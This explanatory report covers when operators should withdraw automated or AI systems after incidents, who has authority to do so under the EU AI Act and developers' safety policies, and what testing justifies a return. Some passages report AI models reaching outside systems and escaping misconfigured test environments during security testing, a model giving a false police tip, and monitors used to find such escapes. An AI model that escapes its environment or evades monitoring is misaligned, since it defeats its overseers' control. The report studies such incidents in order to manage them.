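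Finding and correcting the fault can reverse the answer again. Suppose engineers reproduce the failure, correct it and confirm that it explains the incident. The incident then provides little evidence about other faults, and the system has otherwise completed 200,000 uses without harm. Its expected rate falls to 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83 per million uses, which is lower than practised staff could achieve, so the operator should leave it on.

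These three estimates, 3.5, 1.67 and 0.83, differ mainly in what the operator knows about the cause. Running the same inputs through a copy of the system is therefore often more useful than refining the statistics. Failing to reproduce the fault doesn't prove that it's gone, since the trigger may be something nobody recorded. The Fort Totten fault, for example, appeared at one transmitter setting but not at others.

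### When one incident leads to another

Incidents can also depend on each other because an AI agent reuses its own earlier work. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown where it was. Three minutes later, the agent reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code containing that step. Once the agent records such a mistake in its working notes, it may base its next decisions on that mistake.

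Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident raises the rate of further incidents for a while. With only one type of incident, the rate at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, the tᵢ are the times of earlier incidents, and φ is the extra risk from each, which shrinks as time passes. If each incident triggers an average of 0.5 more, each background incident leads to a cluster averaging 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 incidents, including itself. The full model has two types of incident, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and either can trigger the other.

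The researchers used two sets of agent logs to test whether earlier errors help predict later ones. In the first, they fitted the model to some coding sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. It predicted the timing of errors better than a similar model that ignored earlier errors. Earlier failures also improved the predictions in the second set, which contained 9,017 decisions by agents working on tasks with conflicting goals.

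This is weak evidence that errors cause more errors. Only eight of the 78 coding sessions contained more than one error, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and the error labels provisional. Hard tasks could also produce several errors without one causing another. If so, handing over to a person after the first error would not remove the cause of later ones, because the person would face the same hard task.

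The rest of the work simulates a supervisor who can let the AI run alone or put a person in charge. The person still uses the AI's suggestions but decides how carefully to check them. Checking reduces the spread of incidents but takes effort. The simulation also penalizes the supervisor for human time, unstable results and every switch between the two modes. The researchers trained a program by trial and error to make these choices, and it scored better than leaving either the AI or a person in charge throughout.

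The table gives the share of time that the trained program left a person in charge.

| Simulated conditions | Starting with the AI | Starting with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering at half the standard strength | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Standard conditions | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Clustering at 1.5 times the standard strength | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Fixed cost of human operation 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Fixed cost of human operation 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |
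| Switching fee doubled | 43.0% | 82.5% |

Stronger clustering makes human control more worthwhile. The cost of human time matters just as much, so two operators with equally risky agents could reasonably make different choices. When switching is expensive, it makes more sense to stay in the current mode. An operator that knows it will struggle to restart its system should therefore expect a withdrawal to last and use a long T in the formula.

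In the simulation, checking by a person suppresses only the incidents that earlier ones set off, so human control prevents clusters of incidents but does little about isolated errors. With the standard settings, a run that starts with the AI in charge has about 5.4 incidents, and about 4.8 of them are background incidents that occur however carefully the person checks.

These results depend on the model's assumptions about detection and supervision. In the model, the supervisor sees every incident promptly, whereas the housing benefit agency took weeks to learn of its wrong refusals. Yan and colleagues note that if detection is slow, incidents can build up before anyone takes over, which may make continuous supervision more valuable. The model also assumes that checking stops errors from spreading and that the person never gets out of practice. Switches happen after a random delay, so the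 model doesn't cover emergencies that need an immediate override.

The extra risk from a cluster of incidents fades, so it may be reasonable to give the agent back its work after a period without incidents. If the incidents came from a repeatable fault, however, a quiet period may only mean that the trigger hasn't come up again.

### How people judge a system after seeing it fail

The people who make these estimates have usually just seen the system fail, and that can distort their judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict real business students' performance from details in their applications. Participants first saw how a statistical model's predictions had turned out, how their own had turned out, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

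People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, although it was more accurate than they were. This was true even of those who had seen the model do better than the human, who made up 83% of the people shown both sets of results across five studies. Seeing human mistakes didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on a human. The pattern also appeared in a second task, in which human predictions had nearly twice the model's error, and in a repeat of that study with 1,036 people.

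The participants seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions rather than their own. This comparison is only suggestive because it draws on separate experiments, but staff whose work a system has taken over may judge it most harshly. A manager should ask these staff for evidence of errors but treat their opinion on whether to switch the system off with more caution.

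More recent experiments suggest that the type of mistake matters. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments, including a direct replication of an influential earlier study. Mistakes that even a non-expert could confidently recognise put people off more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. Participants avoided people who made blatant mistakes much as they avoided algorithms that did, so the aversion is not only a prejudice against machines.

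This could lead operators to withdraw the wrong systems. Anyone who sees a screenshot of advice to put glue on pizza can tell it's wrong, but an overstated income looks like any other number on a form. The benefit system could therefore do far more damage before anyone called for its withdrawal.

People don't always overreact to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five errors in ten attempts. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Their average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 respectively. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates they had seen, the chance would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The bids fell by six cents while the value fell by twenty. Participants had to write the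 instructions themselves, which may partly explain why they bid less than the chance was worth. The experiment also offered no human alternative.

That experiment also found no significant difference between errors on easy and hard diagrams, which fits poorly with the idea that obvious mistakes damage trust most. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, found that trust in AI advice declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over another. Any correction for aversion should therefore be modest, and some operators will instead trust a failing system for too long.

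A simple remedy is to show decision-makers the error rates of both the system and the human operators. In an experiment in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025), guidance on the accuracy of algorithmic and human forecasts could eliminate the effects of feedback on people's preferences. Dietvorst's participants saw both sets of predictions one by one and still avoided the model, so a summary of accuracy may work better than seeing individual predictions. Giving people some control over the system's output may also help, but *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024) only partly reproduced earlier evidence for this.

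Better information won't remove every objection. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, a review of many studies found that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. An applicant facing eviction may well want a person to look at the case, even if the system makes fewer mistakes.

An operator might ask a language model for a less emotional opinion, but the model may have biases of its own. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson showed eight models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. When the models had to bet on one, they chose the algorithm too often, even when it was clearly worse. But when asked directly how much they trusted each, they rated human experts higher.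 The main results come from models available in 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. An operator can test a model by swapping the labels "human" and "algorithm" and seeing whether its advice changes.

### Criteria for deciding

1. **Stop the system at once if its next failure could be catastrophic** and nobody can show that a working protection layer would prevent it. If people can't do the work safely either, stop the service or put the equipment into a safe state.
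2. **Try to reproduce the failure before calculating a rate.** If the fault repeats only under certain conditions, withdraw the system from those conditions. If it came with an update, roll back.
3. **If nobody can explain the failure, include the chance that it will recur.** Withdraw the system if its expected harm is then higher than that of the people available today, after counting the costs of the changeover.
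4. **Compare the likely length of the withdrawal with the break-even point.** If out-of-practice staff would do worse than the system at first, a withdrawal that will probably end before they make up for it isn't worth starting.
5. **Give scarce staff the cases where they prevent the most harm.** Twelve caseworkers can do more good by deciding the claims the system gets wrong than by working through all 1,000 in order.
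6. **Treat a second error soon after the first as a reason to take over from an AI agent**, especially if the agent is still using the work that contained the first one. This requires someone who will notice the errors quickly.
7. **Write down the thresholds before an incident, and recalculate as evidence arrives.** The agency could decide now that it will send a group of claims to caseworkers if the system wrongly refuses more than, say, one in ten of them. It could then act on the first sample that exceeded the limit, whether or not the errors had reached the news.

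## Who decides on a withdrawal, and what do laws and company policies require?

Thresholds for a withdrawal are useful only if someone has the authority to act on them. The organisation using the system should usually have that authority, because it knows who could take over the work. From December 2027, EU law will require organisations to suspend some high-risk AI systems if they have reason to think the systems are dangerous. Most other rules either leave the decision to a regulator or require only a report or a published plan. The safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify which incidents would lead them to take a released model out of use.

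### Four parties who could act

Suppose the housing benefit agency rents its AI system from a developer. Four parties could try to stop it from deciding claims.

| Party | What it knows | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Recent changes to the model, and faults that other customers have reported | Sales, reputation and possibly compensation |
| The agency | Its applicants, its queue and its staff | Public trust, and the cost of doing the work another way |
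| Caseworkers | The details of the claims they check | Their standing with managers if they raise a false alarm |
| The regulator | Incident reports from many organisations | Its credibility if it acts too late or without good reason |

The developer may be the only party that can tell whether a fault affects every customer. But it doesn't know that this agency has twelve caseworkers and needs fifty, so switching the model off could protect other customers while leaving most benefit applicants in a queue. Caseworkers could notice a contradictory payslip long before a manager sees a trend, but they may be too harsh in judging a system that took over their work.

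A regulator can compare incidents across companies and overrule a company that has a financial reason to keep its system running. But it usually learns about problems late and depends on what companies tell it. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about its test pilot's slow reaction.

The agency is therefore best placed to choose between a partial and a full withdrawal. The developer should act if the fault is dangerous for all its customers, and the regulator should step in if the agency won't protect the people it is harming. In the example, an advice charity spotted the wrong refusals before any of the four did, so the agency also needs somebody who will take outside complaints seriously.

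### Why a customer may be unable to restore an old version

Many organisations use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, so they have no copy of it. If the developer has replaced or retired the previous version, the customer can't roll back to it. ChatGPT users who disliked the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 had to wait for OpenAI to restore the earlier model.

Some developers let business customers choose a specific dated version of a model, which prevents unexpected changes until the developer retires that version. An organisation that runs a downloaded model can keep the old version indefinitely. To return to it, the organisation also has to restore the instructions, reference data and connected software that the old version used.

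Before signing a contract, the agency could ask the developer to keep the previous version available for, say, three months after each update, and to give notice before retiring it. The developer would have to pay to run two versions and might refuse to keep one with a known security flaw. In that case the agency would need another fallback.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets different duties for the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

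Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override an output or halt the system in a safe state, for example with a stop button. For the benefit system, a safe state could mean that no refusal letters go out. The article doesn't specify when to halt a system.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which reproduces the Act's text, a deployer must suspend use of an AI system if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. "Risk" here means a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose.

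This is close to the cause-first view, because the deployer can't wait until it has found the fault. But the article doesn't cover who would take over or whether they would do better. The agency could argue that a system that makes fewer errors than its caseworkers poses an acceptable risk, but it is unclear from the text whether that argument would succeed.

The article also refers to suspending "the use of that system" and doesn't mention suspending part of it. The agency could argue for limiting a withdrawal to weekly earners because the system presents no unacceptable risk to other applicants, but it would need evidence. Otherwise, it might have to withdraw the system completely to comply with the law.

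Providers have more choice. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 20* requires a provider to act immediately if it has reason to consider that its system breaches the Act. It must correct the system, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", so a prompt update could be enough. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem. National authorities can order a correction, withdrawal or recall if they find a breach.

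After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident to the authorities, usually within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several purposes for these reports, including warning authorities early about harmful patterns and making companies accountable.

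Article 73 also requires providers investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An operator that wants to roll back quickly should therefore first save the faulty version, its settings and its logs.

### The new dates, and the Commission's powers

The duties to correct and suspend high-risk systems don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 with an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It did so because, according to the recitals, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check systems.

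According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider's duty to correct now starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefit decisions. It starts on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The deployer's duty to suspend is in the same part of the Act and starts on the same dates.

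According to the same site, incident reporting starts on August 2, 2026. It's unclear how much reporting will achieve before the other rules for high-risk systems apply. In the meantime, other laws can still force a system to stop, as when Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which is one of the ways AI in a product can be classed as high-risk. Under its recitals, AI intended only for automation, convenience or efficiency doesn't fulfil a safety function. This brings the law closer to the distinction engineers make between the part that performs a task and the protection layer. However, a fault in the part that performs the task can still hurt people if the protection layer also fails, as it did at Fort Totten.

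General-purpose models, which customers can adapt to many tasks, have separate rules under the EU AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

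A decision by the Commission could affect far more people than one agency's decision. If the Commission had a widely used model taken off the market, thousands of organisations might need a replacement at the same time. The Act doesn't require the Commission to check first whether those organisations could do the work by hand.

### American and Australian rules

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the most direct guidance on switching AI off. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023, advises organisations to have a way to replace, disengage or deactivate a system that does not perform as intended, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so.

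Driverless cars are more tightly controlled because companies need permits to run them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used this power to suspend Cruise, and it later banned Waymo's cars from freeways while letting them continue city trips. Permits let the regulator act before a court has decided who was at fault and match the restriction to the danger, but riders still have to find their own alternative transport.

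State laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to withdraw a model after an incident.

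California's law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework contained a clear trigger for withdrawing a model, the state could penalise a developer that ignored it. This makes written commitments more valuable to the public but also gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

Australia's technical standard for government AI is more practical. It recommends a rollback strategy that protects data from corruption, health checks before a new version receives any work, and a way to shift traffic between the old and new versions. For example, an agency that moves claims to a new version gradually can stop after the first few hundred if something looks wrong. The standard's rollback section has no equivalent plan for handing work to people.

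| Rule or guidance | What it provides for after a failure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty on deployers | Suspend a high-risk system that may present a risk | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU duty on providers | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaches the Act | Same dates |
| EU incident reporting | Report serious incidents | Since August 2026 |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | The Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Since August 2026 |
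| California driverless permits | The regulator can stop some or all driverless trips | In force |
| California SB 53 | Report the incident and follow the published framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Report the incident | From January 2027 |
| NIST framework | Have a way to deactivate the system | Voluntary |
| Australian standard | Return to the last stable version | Guidance for government agencies |

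Of these rules, only the EU's duty on deployers requires an organisation to stop using a system without waiting for an order. None of them ensures that the system's work continues afterwards.

### What developers commit to after release

Large AI developers also publish their own policies on severe risks. Most of the triggers in these policies are capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. An incident is a different kind of evidence, because a model can cause harm without gaining any new capability.

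OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves final decisions to the chief executive or someone they designate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse a decision. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can review it urgently while its chair works with OpenAI's leaders on an immediate response. If safeguards seem to be failing, OpenAI promises to check the evidence and review whether they are sufficient. That review could lead to a withdrawal, but the framework doesn't specify how bad the failure would have to be.

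OpenAI was preparing a new version of this framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was still using the existing version on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* classified the Astra model as a critical cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the company's incident response plan. Its teams investigate and contain problems reported by monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or the press. They look for the root cause and consider whether the law requires a report.

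OpenAI's closest equivalent to a withdrawal trigger is in its documentation for each release, which records why it considers the model's severe risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. If a serious incident undermines the reasoning for a model covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI reassesses the risks and updates its report. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to taking the model out of use in the meantime, or name anyone who can withdraw it.

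Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Anthropic publishes these assessments every three to six months, with extra ones for significantly more capable models. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being dangerous too, the board and an independent trust must also approve.

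Anthropic's commitment to pause used to be firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Under the current policy, the company would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its specific commitments don't cover, and the policy's main sections list no incident that would require one. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

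Anthropic's reason for the change is that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the field to less careful ones. This is a serious argument about training new models, but it is weaker for a faulty model already in use, because the developer can often offer customers an earlier version. If it can't, customers may move to a competitor with poorer safeguards, and the developer should consider that risk.

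Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on capability thresholds. The April 2026 version added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm (Rijo, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, 2026). The framework also has an alert threshold to show when a model is getting close to a threshold for severe harm. A corporate governance body has to approve the safety argument before general release (ConductAtlas, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*). After release, Google monitors its models and can act against users' accounts (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). Closing an account stops a person who is misusing a model, but doesn't help if the model makes mistakes for everyone.

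In its critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The same concern applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own executives make the main decisions. There is good reason to let the companies act first, because they can act quickly, but they also have the most revenue to lose by withdrawing a model.

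The agency's wrong refusals would probably not count as severe under any of these policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 2026 framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI's incident response plan is broader, so the company might still act on a report from the agency, but the agency can't rely on that.

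OpenAI's two frameworks and the main sections of Anthropic's policy also contain no plan for customers to continue their work manually. *Deployment Corrections* raised this issue in 2023 with a scenario in which a developer helps safety-critical customers switch to human operation. Developers could fairly reply that they can't write a staffing plan for every customer, but they could promise a notice period for less urgent withdrawals and tell customers which older version would remain available.

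Developers have acted without written triggers. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days, and in August 2026 it paused its largest planned training run of one type after an unreleased model reached outside systems. But customers can't prepare for a decision whose conditions nobody has written down, so they need their own plans.

### Triggers and false alarms

A usable plan first specifies what evidence will lead to action. The main objection to a fixed trigger is that it will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong, but the agency can estimate how often that will happen.

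Suppose 2% of the system's refusals are normally wrong, and the fault raises this to 20%. Each working day, two caseworkers reread 40 refusals chosen at random. If they identify every mistake, the chance of setting off the trigger depends on how many wrong refusals it requires.

| Wrong refusals needed | False alarms in 250 working days | Chance of catching the fault on its first day |
|---|---|---|
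| 2 | 48 | Over 99% |
| 3 | 11 | 99% |
| 4 | 2 | 97% |
| 6 | One in about 29 years | 84% |

Four looks like a good choice. With it, the agency would have about two false alarms a year and would almost certainly have caught the fault on the first day rather than the fifteenth. That could have prevented about 560 of the 600 wrong refusals.

A smaller fault would take longer to find. If 5% of refusals were wrong, the trigger would have a 14% chance of going off each day, so the agency would take about seven working days on average to find the fault. It could reread more refusals or use a lower trigger, but staff would learn to ignore the alarms if too many were false. Metro's control centre missed the warning about Fort Totten among thousands of routine alarms.

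The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. If the agency switched off the whole system after four wrong refusals, one day's false alarm would add 760 claims to the queue. If it only assigned several caseworkers to the affected type of claim, a false alarm would take up a few days of their work at most. The agency should therefore use sensitive triggers for small, reversible steps and require stronger evidence before a full withdrawal, unless the next failure could be catastrophic.

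Some triggers need no statistics. OpenAI, for example, trains models in an environment without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A false alarm there interrupts an experiment, which is much less harmful than interrupting benefit payments.

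No list of triggers can cover every failure, so the plan should also let staff call for an urgent review of anything they can't explain, and give outsiders such as the advice charity a person to contact.

### Authority for the person on duty

The plan should name somebody on every shift who can take the first step without asking a manager. Knight Capital's technicians had no such guidance and left the servers trading while they looked for the fault.

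EU law supports this only in part. The relevant rules, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, require that people who oversee a high-risk system have the necessary competence, training and authority. But they also leave deployers free to organise their own resources, so an agency might formally comply and still require staff to get three signatures before stopping the system.

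Managers may worry that one nervous or resentful employee could stop an important service. The plan can reduce this risk by limiting what one person can do alone. At the benefit agency, the caseworker on duty could hold all refusal letters until the next morning while approvals continue. If the hold proved unnecessary, some letters would be a day late. A senior manager would then have to decide whether to release the letters, start a partial withdrawal or go further.

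The agency should also promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith. Otherwise some employees will wait, weighing certain trouble for themselves against possible harm to strangers. Managers can still review repeated false alarms and improve the training or the trigger.

### The people who take over

The plan should list which caseworkers are available, how many claims they can decide in a day and when they last did so without the system, rather than just assign the work to "caseworkers". The agency would then find that it can cover a partial withdrawal of up to 240 claims a day, or fewer if it also has to reopen old refusals. For a larger withdrawal, the plan has to set out which claims come first and where extra staff would come from.

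This preparation costs money, and most of it may never be needed. The agency can reduce the cost by preparing for the partial withdrawals it is most likely to need rather than keeping fifty people ready. But it should still run drills, because a list of names doesn't show whether people can do the work. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework and chose to test its safeguards continuously by attacking them. That may test the safeguards better, but it doesn't test whether staff know what to do when the safeguards fail.

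The list should also include the developer's emergency contact and whoever controls the payroll data. NATS lost hours because its engineers called their software's manufacturer late.

### A review date

Every withdrawal should have a date on which a named person decides whether to continue it. Without one, a temporary measure can last for years because nobody has to defend it. At the benefit agency, the first review of a full withdrawal should come within a day or two, because the queue grows quickly. The first review of a partial withdrawal that four caseworkers can handle could wait a week.

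A deadline could also push managers into switching a dangerous system back on. The plan should therefore require a decision by that date rather than an automatic return, and should state in advance the conditions for resuming use. If the manager extends the withdrawal, they should record why, how much harm the delay is causing and when they will review the decision. If the manager misses the date, the decision should pass to somebody more senior while the system stays off.

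## What evidence should bring an automated system back?

On the review date, the best evidence for switching the system back on is usually that engineers have found and repaired the cause of the incident and shown that the system now handles the inputs that led to it. The manager in charge of the withdrawal can't wait for a long record without harm, because the system can't build one while it is off, and for rare harms the wait would be too long for any operator.

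### Why returning is harder than withdrawing

An incident gives the operator a reason to withdraw a system, but no similar event shows that it is ready to return. A withdrawn system produces no new live results, so a manager who keeps asking for them won't get any. The manager also risks more blame for bringing the system back than for leaving it off, because everybody would know who approved the return if it failed, while nobody is blamed for the scattered human errors it would have prevented.

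Those errors can come to seem normal. Investigators explained most of Metro's red-signal overruns by inexperience, inattention or poor radio communication, so no single overrun cast doubt on manual driving itself. Safety engineers describe a related process as normalisation of deviance, in which people see a warning sign so often without a disaster that they stop reacting to it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, list it among the reasons staff might stop a dangerous AI agent too late. They also list the opposite mistake, overcorrecting after an incident by intervening too readily. During a withdrawal, staff could easily be too suspicious of the system and too used to their own mistakes. The housing benefit agency should therefore keep checking a sample of its caseworkers' decisions, using the same method it uses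 to check the system's decisions.

### Testing the repair

Once the cause is confirmed, the operator knows which inputs to test. Suppose the agency's engineers find that the payroll database changed its format, and that the system now reads some people's monthly pay as weekly pay. They can run the 1,200 affected claims through the repaired system and compare the results with the payslips. They should run the faulty version on the same claims first. If it doesn't repeat its mistakes, the test isn't reproducing the incident, and a pass by the repaired version is weak evidence that the repair worked.

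*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why a targeted test is so valuable. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time. One pass is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to general test prompts, if the dangerous model causes harm once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. A test that both models fail 90% of the time provides no evidence of whether a model is safe, even if the failure rate looks alarming.

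Testing a repaired AI agent is hard because each action affects what happens next. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an operator can learn by replaying old logs under a new rule, such as a stricter gate that blocks risky commands. The log is reliable up to the first step that the new rule would have changed. If the gate ends the task there, the operator can work out the result, but if the agent may try something else, the log can't show what it would have tried.

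In their experiment, the researchers could not determine from a log of 7,200 tasks whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then restored the saved state at each blocked command and reran only those tasks. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with about half as many calls to the agent. They also found that logs need to record when harm occurred. Without the timing, they could not tell whether a gate would have stopped the agent before or after the damage, and the upper limit on harm rose by as much as 2.5 times. An operator has to arrange such logs and saved states before the incident.

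The same fault may exist elsewhere, as Metro found when it tested other track circuits. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation records after its models reached outside systems during security tests. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. The monitors found that models had used misconfigured test environments, but found no case of a model breaking out of a correctly enclosed one. A clean result from such a search covers only the fault it was designed to find. This one was designed to find escapes, and the false police tip that the company disclosed in October was a different kind of failure.

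### How many uses without harm are enough?

If each use has a probability p of causing harm and uses are independent, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm after n harmless uses is about 3/n.

When an error is common, it takes little time to show that the repaired system makes it less often than caseworkers do. If the agency's caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of eligible weekly earners, the repaired system would have to process about 30 of these earners' claims without a wrong refusal. The agency receives that many in less than half a day, though the claims tested should come from many different employers.

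The hypothetical system in the earlier calculation handles a million uses a month, and practised staff would cause 1.25 harms per million uses. To show that it causes fewer, the system would have to complete 3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4 million uses without harm, which would take almost two and a half months of full operation.

A system that is safer than the staff would often fail this test. If its true rate of harm were 1 per million uses, which is lower than the staff's, it would have only a 9% chance of completing 2.4 million uses without harm. After one harm, it would need about 3.8 million uses in total to pass. An operator who insists on 95% confidence will therefore keep out many systems that would reduce harm.

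The evidence for bringing a system back must also include the incident that led to its withdrawal. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a cautious rule, proposed by Littlewood and Wright in 1997, under which testers keep a failure in the record after a repair and assume that the repair changed nothing. In one example, testers start by treating all failure rates as equally likely and want to be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 requests. They need 4,602 successful requests in a row if there are no failures, but 9,229 requests in total after one failure. Testers who commit only to a few broad beliefs about the software could need more than 52,000.

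This is stricter than the earlier calculation, which dropped the incident from the record once engineers had corrected its cause. The invented system's estimated rate was 1.67 harms per million uses with the incident and 0.83 without it. The staff's rate of 1.25 is halfway between, so if a failed repair would leave the system's rate at 1.67, the operator should bring the system back when the repair is more likely than not to have worked. If a failed repair could leave a repeatable fault that causes 20 harms per million, the operator has to be about 98% sure that the repair worked. Reproducing the original failure can provide that confidence much sooner than observing millions of uses.

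### Harms too rare to count

If a harm is so serious that it must happen less than once in 100 million uses, the operator would need 300 million uses without it. At a million uses a month, that would take 25 years.

Small safety tests fall even further short. Kaur considers a set of 520 harmful prompts, on which a result of no failures can show only that a model's failure rate is below about 0.6%. Such a result is informative about common failures but gives almost no information about rare ones. If a developer thinks it equally likely that the model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, seeing no failures lowers the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 44%. If the two equally likely rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result lowers it to about 7%.

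When a harm takes an agent several steps, the amount of real use that a clean test supports also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps and an agent that fails all ten tests of each step. It calculates how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The tests support 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. An operator could therefore justify more attempts from the same tests by erasing the agent's files and notes after a failed task. The calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

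Near misses are more frequent than harms, so they provide evidence sooner. If a system has 100 near misses for each harm, and that ratio holds, 24,000 uses without a near miss are as reassuring as 2.4 million without a harm. But the repair may change the ratio, and near misses are useful evidence only if they share a cause with the harm. Metro's platform overruns at Judiciary Square came from a fault in detecting markers, so they were poor evidence about whether trains would collide.

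Language models allow a finer measurement because the same question can produce many harmless answers and an occasional harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a dangerous answer, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst risk among far more questions. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

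The method could warn an operator about a danger that hasn't yet appeared in a test. But it is too imprecise for choosing between a system with 0.83 harms per million and staff with 1.25, and it assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

### When a new version returns

Repairing a system changes it, so its earlier record no longer fully applies. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation of a million operating hours, at least two years' experience and detailed documentation of even minor changes for industrial systems at the two highest safety levels. A developer that replaces its model every few months would never collect two years of experience with any version.

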